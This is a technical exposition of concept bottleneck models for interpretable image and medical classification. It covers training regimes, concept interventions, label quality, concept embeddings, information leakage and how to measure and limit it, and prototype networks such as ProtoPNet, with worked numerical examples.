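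In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, the task loss can change the concept scores to make them more useful for predicting the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that a small λ improves task performance but produces poorly learned concepts, while values above about 10 can leave the task poorly learned.

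The architecture guarantees that the prediction depends on the input only through the concept scores. For the prediction also to be accurate, the rest of the input must add almost nothing about the correct answer once the concepts are known. Knab and colleagues write this condition as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*, meaning that *y* is independent of *x* given *c*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *I* is the information that the input provides about the answer when the concepts are already known. A model for recognising reptiles violates this condition if nobody labelled scales. The model then either loses the information about scales or carries it in the scores of other concepts, and the second case is called leakage.

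### Birds and knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the three regimes on the bird photographs, with 112 attributes and 200 species, and on 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients. The x-ray model used 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. It predicted the grade from the concepts with a small three-layer network, while the bird model used a single linear layer to predict the species from the attributes.

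| Model | Arthritis grade error | Arthritis concept error | Species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, in grades for the answer and in standard deviations for the concepts.

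On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. This kind of task suits a bottleneck best, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. On birds, the independent and sequential models were more than six percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and joint training recovered most of that loss.

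A third kind of model had the lowest species error, 16.2%. It learned to predict the attributes as a side task but didn't compute the species from them. Concept labels can therefore improve a network's accuracy, even though a bottleneck reduces it. But editing a concept in this model doesn't change the predicted species, so it lacks the main benefit of a bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear case to see when a bottleneck should help. The concepts are noisy linear functions of an input with *d* numbers, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. The noise has variance σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the answer. With unlimited training data, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to a standard model's is at most

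((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and an answer ten times as noisy as the concepts, this is (0.01 × 10 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.1. A bottleneck should therefore help most when a few reliable concepts summarise a large input. Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions, so the formula is more a guide to intuition than a prediction.

The last row of the table compares ante-hoc and post-hoc methods directly. The trained bottlenecks got about 97% of bird attributes right, and linear probes on the standard network got 91%. These accuracies understate the difference because absent attributes outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would also score well. The F1 score, which depends on how many of the present attributes a model finds and how many of its "present" predictions are correct, was 0.92 for the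 bottleneck and 0.77 for the probes. On x-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck and 0.72 for the probes.

The bottleneck had an advantage because its whole network was trained on the concept labels, while the probes could use only what the standard network had learned. The comparison is still relevant because someone choosing between the two methods faces the same difference. If the important concepts are known before training and labels exist, it is worth training on them.

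Training a network to predict concepts can also make it rely less on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a new background, using one type of scene per species during training and shuffling the pairs for the test. The standard network misclassified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a poor predictor of it. This wouldn't be true of an attribute found in only one species.

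### Correcting one score

Suppose a bird model has four concepts and a linear output layer that chooses between two species. It gives a photograph these scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wings | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | −1 | 3 |
| White belly | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crown | 0.1 | −1 | −2 |

The totals are

A: 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.2

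B: 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.3

To convert the totals to probabilities, the model raises *e* to each total and divides by the sum. Species A gets 71% and B gets 29%. A birdwatcher then notices that the beak is clearly hooked and changes the hooked-beak score from 0.2 to 1. A's total falls by 0.8 to 1.4, and B's rises by 2.4 to 3.7. The model now gives species B 91%. The birdwatcher changed the prediction without retraining the model and can see from the weights exactly why it changed.

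An intervention changes only the concept values the model uses to make its prediction. Setting "bone spur" to zero shows what grade the model would give without that finding, but not how surgically removing the spur would affect a patient.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They had used separate data to find which concepts were most useful to correct, and they corrected those first.

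For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together in 28 groups, since a person who names the wing colour settles every wing-colour attribute at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the order was random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never misidentifies a concept and all birds of a species have the same attributes.

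The training regime also affected how much interventions helped. The independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the others without interventions, but the best once all ten concepts were corrected. Its output part had learned from true concept labels, which are what an intervention supplies. The output parts of the other two had learned from predicted scores, so true values were less like their training inputs.

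The sequential and joint bird models posed a further problem for interventions because their output layer received each concept's logit, a number that can take any value and that the function σ(*ℓ*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*ℓ*) converts to a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit, so there is no natural value to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". When they instead fed probabilities to the output layer of a joint model, interventions worked better, but the species error without interventions rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

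In a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the main experiment, intervening by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones slightly increased the error. The output part had evidently learned to use the concept scores in a way that didn't match their names. Interventions on x-rays also helped less when a linear layer replaced the three-layer output network, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. This is a drawback because the linear layer is easier for people to read.

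### What the labels required

The x-ray labels came from radiologists. Two of them read each image for the overall grade and for joint space narrowing, with a procedure for resolving important disagreements. Only one assessed the other concepts, and only in patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. All other patients got zeros for these concepts, on the assumption that there was nothing to find. This made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart using the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged those grades. They also dropped 8 of the 18 concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays.

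Labelling the bird photographs took about 3.7 million judgements, one for each of 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs. A single non-expert crowdworker made each judgement, and some attributes were hard to distinguish. One worker might call a belly red and another call it rufous, a reddish brown. Because of this noise, Koh and colleagues took the majority vote within each species. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

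The vote removed noise but also real variation, such as differences between males and females. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compared the cleaned labels with the original ones and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when the comparison was restricted to judgements the workers had marked as definite, so workers' uncertainty isn't the main cause of the disagreement. At least some of the time, a bottleneck model with 97% concept accuracy is therefore predicting what is typical of the species rather than what the photograph shows.

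The cleaned labels also give every species a unique list of attributes. A model that recognised the species by any means could infer all 112 attributes from it and get a perfect concept score without detecting each attribute in the image.

### When concepts are missing

Because each list belongs to one species, the cleaned labels determine the answer completely, and the independence assumption holds automatically, which it doesn't with the original labels. The audit trained three kinds of classifier to predict species from the original labels for the same 112 attributes, and the best was right for only 37.5% of the photographs. Mistakes in the labels account for some of the shortfall, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit. Still, it suggests that the attributes people can mark in a single photograph are far from enough to identify 200 species.

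Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately made the problem worse by keeping only 22 of the attributes. An independently trained bottleneck then classified 47.6% of birds correctly. Incomplete attribute sets are normal outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept beforehand.

One remedy is a side channel, which lets some information reach the output without passing through the labelled concepts. A hybrid model, for example, adds unlabelled neurons beside the concept neurons. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that the side channel may carry its own evidence about a concept that a user is trying to correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that a side channel can cause the model to ignore concepts. In a test on pictures of clothing, the side-channel neurons varied a lot for shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts couldn't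 fully identify, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they could. Randomly switching off the side channel during training (dropout) slowed the channel's learning and helped the model keep using the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga added a different term to the training objective, the task loss after all the labelled concepts are set to their true values. This rewards the model for using corrected concepts well and for relying on the unlabelled neurons only for information the concepts lack. With this term, a hybrid with the 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons reached 73.3% and responded well to interventions, while large hybrids trained without it hardly responded.

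The hybrid also looked fairly readable by one measure. On average, 4.31 of the five largest output weights for each species belonged to the same concepts as in the independent model, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random seeds. But the five largest weights show little about the combined effect of 500 other neurons. The hybrid's accuracy was almost 26 percentage points higher than the independent model's, and its list of concepts can't explain most of that gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model restricted to an incomplete list would explain no more and would be much less accurate. That is a good argument for the hybrid as a tool, though users should know that its explanations are partial.

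### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts instead of beside them. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than by one score. For each picture and each concept *i*, it computes two embeddings, *c*ᵢ⁺ for "present" and *c*ᵢ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function uses both to estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that the concept is present, and the model mixes them accordingly:

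*c*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ⁻

Suppose the model has two embeddings for "hooked beak", (3, 1) for present and (−1, 2) for absent, and gives the concept a probability of 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (3, 1) + 0.9 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.9). If a user says that the beak is hooked, the probability becomes 1 and the mixture becomes (3, 1). The output layer receives the mixtures for all the concepts joined end to end.

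Training minimises the same kind of weighted sum as a joint bottleneck, but adds a procedure called RandInt. At each step, RandInt has a 0.25 chance of replacing each predicted probability with the true label, which trains the model to use corrections. The team compared CEMs with standard networks, joint bottlenecks and hybrids. All the models used a linear output layer.

| Task | Standard network | Ordinary bottleneck | Hybrid | CEM |
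|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces, 6 of 8 concepts | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Pairs of arrows | 97.6% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Exactly one of two concepts | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

In the face task, eight yes-or-no attributes defined 256 classes, but the models had labels for only six of the attributes. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. In the arrow task, the models had to predict whether two arrows pointed in roughly the same direction, but the two concepts recorded only how each arrow compared with a fixed reference. Ordinary bottlenecks did no better than guessing on this task.

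The last task is different because its two concepts fully determine the label. The ordinary bottleneck failed because a linear layer cannot compute "one or the other but not both" from two yes-or-no scores. A more flexible output network would have solved the task without embeddings, so only the face and arrow results show embeddings making up for missing concepts.

With only 28 of the 112 bird attributes used in training, the CEM still reached 76.8% and the hybrid reached 77.2%. The two differed mainly in their response to interventions, which clearly improved the CEM but had little effect on the hybrid. On birds with all 112 attributes, correct interventions tended to help ordinary bottlenecks more than the CEM, but wrong ones also hurt them more. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the "wrong" embedding carries useful information about the picture.

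This is also why a CEM is harder to read. In an ordinary bottleneck, a score of 1 for "hooked beak" has the same effect on each species' score in every picture. In a CEM, the embedding for a hooked beak might be (3, 1) in one photograph and (1, 4) in another, and the two can support different species. The team found that among white-winged birds, those of the same species had similar embeddings for "white wings". The team presents this as a sign of rich meaning, but it also means that the embedding carries information about the species beyond wing colour. The bird model also has more output weights to inspect. With 16 numbers per concept, it has 112 × 16 × 200 = 358,400 instead of 22,400, so each concept has 16 weights per species instead of one.

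*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* measured how much the displayed scores leave out. Its CEM identified 76.9% of birds, but a linear classifier given only the CEM's concept scores identified 69.7%. With per-image labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Classifiers given the full embeddings roughly matched the CEM in both cases, so the missing information was in the part that users don't see. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that a model can respond well to interventions even if its representation is hard to interpret, so successful corrections are not enough to show that the displayed scores explain a prediction.

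### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Knab and colleagues still list the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as one of two central challenges for bottleneck models, along with finding the concepts. The size of the trade-off now varies greatly with the task and the backbone.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared bottlenecks with linear classifiers trained directly on the same backbone's activations. Their concept scores came from vision-language models, so nobody had to label the pictures. With an older backbone, ResNet-50, a plain bottleneck correctly classified 82.3% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, while the direct classifier got 91.3% right. On 365 types of scene, the figures were 33.6% and 47.3%.

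Part of the gap closed when the team also trained the bottleneck's output layer to imitate the direct classifier's scores, a technique called distillation. This raised accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet and 35.4% on scenes. The choice of vision-language model and backbone made a further difference on the 100 ImageNet classes:

| Backbone | Direct classifier | Best bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% |
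| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% |

With the three newer backbones, the best bottlenecks came within about half a percentage point of the direct classifier, so accuracy alone is no longer much of a reason to avoid a bottleneck on this task. But in the scene results, distillation left a gap of about 12 points with ResNet-50. Tapli and colleagues caution that distilled models need further testing, because their scores may carry information about the answer that the named concepts don't express.

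## Whether a concept layer carries only its concepts

Suppose two bird species both have yellow bellies, and a bottleneck model gives the "yellow belly" concept a score of about 0.83 for species A and about 0.91 for species B. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the output layer receives the exact numbers and can separate them with a large weight. If B's total exceeds A's by 100 × (score − 0.87), the model gives B a probability of 2% when the score is 0.83 and 98% when it is 0.91. Separating the species by a concept on which they don't differ is another case of leakage, which is any information in a concept layer beyond what its named concepts mean.

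Joint training encourages this leak. If the two species are equally common and the model has no other way to separate them, its average task loss can't fall below 0.69. Using the two scores to separate them reduces it to 0.02. Lowering A's score from 0.91 to 0.83 adds only 0.09 to the concept loss for A's photographs, so with λ = 1 the leak makes the total loss much lower.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning. With leakage, the prediction still depends on the input only through the concept scores, as Koh and colleagues intended. The explanation is therefore faithful to the network's computation, but no longer to the concept's meaning, because a "yellow belly" score of 0.91 partly encodes "species B".

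### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models on the knee x-rays, each with only one of the ten concepts. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. The oracle's error shows roughly how well the concept alone can predict the grade.

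| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten. Their lowest error with a single concept, 0.44, came from one of the two least informative concepts, for which the oracle's error was 0.80. That concept's score evidently served as an estimate of the grade. Under the other two training regimes, errors stayed close to the oracle's, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only regime that works as intended.

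They also made heatmaps for the bird concepts. Predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and predictions of "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg, even in independently trained models. They caution that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to this purpose. The species-wide attribute labels could also explain the result, since a model can infer them from the species.

A few weeks later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks too. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no". A model that used only those answers would be right 50% of the time, but the bottleneck model was right 69% of the time.

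The model's concept part was trained without the odd-or-even labels. But a concept score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also carries information about where the input lies relative to other inputs. The "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the digits, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test, each example had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a joint model labels for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third concept, which is present half the time, so the two true labels alone allow 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores was also higher for an example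 with the third concept than for one without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Adding a spare, unlabelled unit didn't help, because the unit didn't reliably pick up the missing concept. Concept whitening, which removes correlations between units, also failed to stop leakage. Uncorrelated units can still share information. For example, a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

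### Nothing in the training forbids it

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could encode the entire photograph and still have a perfect concept loss.

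Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, must predict the concept from the unit and also the unit's value from the concept label. It adds a penalty to enforce the second requirement. For a yes-or-no concept, the target value is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the penalty grows with the square of the unit's distance from the target. The two yellow-belly scores correspond to logits of about 1.6 and 2.3. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which obscures any small difference that remains.

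To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from training and calculated how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the concept labels explained. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of their own bottleneck. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple, controlled pictures, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
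|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple pictures, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy. The task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy had come mostly from leakage. The ordinary model also kept information that was useless for the task, such as the orientation in Shapes3D. This supports the argument, because training did not reward the model for keeping that information.

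The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied data. The penalty did little harm to the concepts, with concept accuracy on birds falling only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Concept embedding models leaked more than ordinary bottlenecks on MPI3D and CIFAR-10. On MPI3D, their leakage was 43.2%, higher even than the 35.0% for a network trained without concepts.

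### Measuring the leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts *ĉ* give about the answer *y* when the true concepts *c* are already known:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, so the method trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. In the yellow-belly example, the true label is always "yes", and the classifier trained on it alone has a loss of 0.69. The classifier that is also trained on the scores has a loss of 0.02, so the estimated leakage is 0.67.

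The team checked the measure on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Random forests often gave negative estimates, though a quantity of information can't be negative. In a preliminary test on trained joint bottlenecks, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose. The team hasn't validated the measure on real data.

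The definition also cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the answer, because *H*(*y* | *c*) is then zero and so is the measured leakage, whatever the scores contain. The cleaned bird labels meet this condition. Yet in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) trained a joint model on such labels with λ = 0.01 that got the species right in 82.1% of photographs but the full list of attributes right in only 0.1%.

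Another check is whether each concept's score contains information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues repeated their three-concept test with labels for all three. The concepts were independent of one another, so each score should have revealed nothing about the other two, but ranking examples by a score put them in the correct order for another concept 63% to 67% of the time.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

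Suppose a birdwatcher using the yellow-belly model sees that a bird of species A has a yellow belly and changes the score from 0.83 to 1. B's lead is now 100 × (1 − 0.87) = 13, so the model is almost certain that the bird is B. The model's original prediction was right, but the correction, though accurate, erased the information that had identified the species.

Havasi and colleagues saw this happen on birds and on hospital records. Sequential and joint models that passed on probabilities got worse as the simulated expert corrected more concepts, and still made mistakes after the expert had supplied every concept, whereas independently trained models improved. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped all their bird models, but for the sequential and joint ones the researchers entered values typical of the training data instead of probabilities of 0 or 1. Some of the damage may therefore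 depend on how users enter corrections. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary bottleneck's error. On the animal photographs, where little had leaked, all the methods responded about equally well to corrections.

Leakage doesn't always have this effect. Espinosa Zarlenga found that concept embedding models and hybrids with a small side channel responded to corrections at least as well as independently trained bottlenecks, even with an incomplete list of concepts. In an embedding model, the leaked information remains after a correction because both embeddings depend on the photograph.

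### Independent training and yes-or-no concepts

With independent training, the output layer can't learn that 0.91 means species B, because it is trained only on the true concept labels. The model is less accurate, though, as it was on the bird photographs.

Another option is to replace soft scores with "yes" or "no" values, often called hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate, while one with hard concepts fell to about 50%, as it should. But rounding hides the difference between a confident "yes" and a doubtful one. The paper recovers some of this information by running the network several times with random units switched off and rounding each result.

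Havasi and colleagues combine hard concepts with independent training. Their model draws a "yes" or "no" for each concept from its predicted probability, repeats this many times, and averages the resulting predictions. Drawing each concept separately causes errors when concepts depend on each other. If an animal has either fur or scales and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws will produce an animal with both and a quarter will produce one with neither. The team therefore had the model predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

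The hospital task was to predict a patient's early warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The model's concept predictions counted as correct only if all 22 were correct.

| Model | Hospital concepts | Warning score | Bird concepts | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
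| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one after another | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The last model almost matched the joint model at predicting species, and its concepts were far better. The hard models had some advantage in the bird comparison because they trained for at least two and a half times as many passes over the data and had a two-layer output network instead of a linear layer. Predicting the concepts in sequence also slows training. On the hospital data, each pass took 173 seconds instead of 27.

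Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, can still leak extra information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true values of 100 random, meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy.

### A side channel for the remainder

Hard concepts can't make up for an incomplete list of concepts. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for birds. When they trained the models on only some of the concepts, the side channel closed the accuracy gap with leaky joint models, and interventions remained effective. The side channel in Mahinpei and colleagues' test had not captured the missing information, probably because the soft scores beside it could also carry that information.

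A user who needs the named concepts to account for the whole prediction can switch the side channel off. A small extra network then estimates its units from the named concepts, so the prediction no longer uses anything else from the input. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

If the concepts provide 1.5 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts and input together provide 2 bits, then *C* = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the concepts lack a quarter of the relevant information. *C* compares amounts of information, whereas the completeness score of Yeh, Kim and colleagues compares accuracies.

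Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) object that a side channel introduces leakage. This is true of the model as a whole, because its predictions still depend partly on information outside the named concepts. The advantage of Havasi and colleagues' design is that this information no longer has to be encoded in the score for "yellow belly", and a user can measure how much the model depends on it.

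### Limiting the concepts per decision

Measures that compare scores with true labels are of little use without concept labels. *VLG-CBM* (2024) instead controls leakage through the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero output weights per class. A penalty during training sets most of the weights to zero, and a stronger penalty gives a lower NEC. A low NEC limits leakage that is spread over many concepts. An unrestricted linear layer can recover the backbone's activations even from a random concept layer if there are about as many concepts as activations.

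De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, but a varied class may need many concepts to cover all its images. They propose instead the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts the concepts that matter for each image. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, NCC takes the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, and then averages these numbers.

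In the earlier example with four concepts and two species, species A had four non-zero weights and species B had three, so NEC is 3.5. For the photograph in that example, A's contributions were 1.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 2.8. The largest two make up 89% of that total and the largest three 96%, so A needs three concepts. B's contributions were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and it also needs three, so NCC for this photograph is 3.

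A low NCC limit can greatly reduce accuracy. De Santis and colleagues tested the method of Oikarinen and colleagues on birds, where it identified 58.1% of species at an NCC of 5 and 71.1% on average over limits from 5 to 30, compared with 76.7% for the original network. De Santis and colleagues' own model lost much less accuracy, identifying 73.7% at an NCC of 5 and 74.2% on average.

Neither count can detect a leak inside a single score. The yellow-belly model and Margeloiu and colleagues' leaky x-ray models each use only one concept. Concept labels can also cause leaks. The original VLG-CBM procedure uses an object-detection model to check for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept can be nearly the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues found that a model trained this way nearly matched the original network's accuracy with an NCC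 of about 1.5, even with random words as concepts. They accept that NCC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether to remove it at all

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends hybrids for incomplete concept lists, calls some leakage benign. Benign leakage must supply information that the concept list lacks. Each concept's own information must also stay in a separate part of the representation, so that correcting the concept can change that part without affecting the rest.

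In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to predict bird species, without any concept loss or bottleneck. The training procedure set 22 of the network's neurons to the true values of 22 attributes and penalised wrong species predictions. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to reflect their attributes, ranking birds with an attribute above birds without it 81% of the time. Training with corrections may therefore matter more for interventions than keeping each score free of other information.

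The case for tolerating leakage is weaker when someone needs to know that a prediction depends only on the listed concepts. A leaky model could have learned a shortcut, such as using the background of a photograph, and the concept scores wouldn't reveal it. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate concern but a general problem of deep networks. However, people build bottlenecks partly to make such shortcuts visible, and a model with an unrestricted leak can't do this.

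## Training a network on concepts it forms itself

A network that forms its own concepts during training can't leak in the same sense, because its concepts have no names to contradict. It learns from the task labels alone, so its training needs some other constraint to encourage concepts a person could recognise. Designers have required the concepts to be sufficient to reconstruct the input, allowed only a few to be active at once, forced them to differ from one another, or tied each one to a piece of a real example.

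### Self-explaining networks

A linear model is easy to read because each feature has one fixed weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the weighted sum but replace the features with learned concepts and let the weights depend on the input:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ θᵢ(*x*) *h*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount of concept *i* in the input and θᵢ(*x*) is its relevance to the class in question. Suppose a handwritten digit scores 0.8 for one concept and 0.1 for another, and their relevances to "seven" are 2 and −3. The contributions are 1.6 and −0.3, so the score for "seven" is 1.3, and the user sees both contributions.

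The formula guarantees little by itself, because a second neural network computes the relevances. That network could do all the classifying while a concept stayed fixed at 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − Σᵢ θᵢ(*x*)∇*h*ᵢ(*x*)‖

The first term is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, and the second is what this gradient would be if the relevances were constant. By the product rule, the difference is Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*x*)∇θᵢ(*x*), the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the relevances. If the concepts were constant, the penalty would equal the size of the whole gradient. Keeping the penalty small makes the model behave like a linear model for inputs close to *x*, though the relevances can still differ greatly between distant inputs.

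The concepts come from an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, whose encoder computes *h*(*x*). It reconstructs the input itself and is trained together with the classifier, unlike a sparse autoencoder applied to a finished network. But the user again interprets a concept by looking at the training examples that score highest on it.

On handwritten digits, the model was 99.1% accurate without the stability penalty and 98.7% accurate with the strongest one tested. The top examples for one concept mostly showed the diagonal stroke of a seven, and those for another showed stylised twos. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 78.6% and the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and simple patterns. The model mistook one deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error. The explanation was useful for diagnosing the mistake, but the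 concepts were probably too crude to identify specific features such as antlers.

### Prototypes from real photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tie each concept to a patch of a training photograph. Their ProtoPNet is the best-known prototype network, and its bird version has 10 prototypes for each of the 200 species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers that represents one patch.
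2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance *d*² between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. A linear layer adds up these similarities, with a weight for each pair of prototype and species.

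In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 at its best match, and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the species' head prototype scored 6.499 and its wing prototype 4.392. Each has a weight of 1, so together they add 10.891 to the species' total, and its other eight prototypes add the rest.

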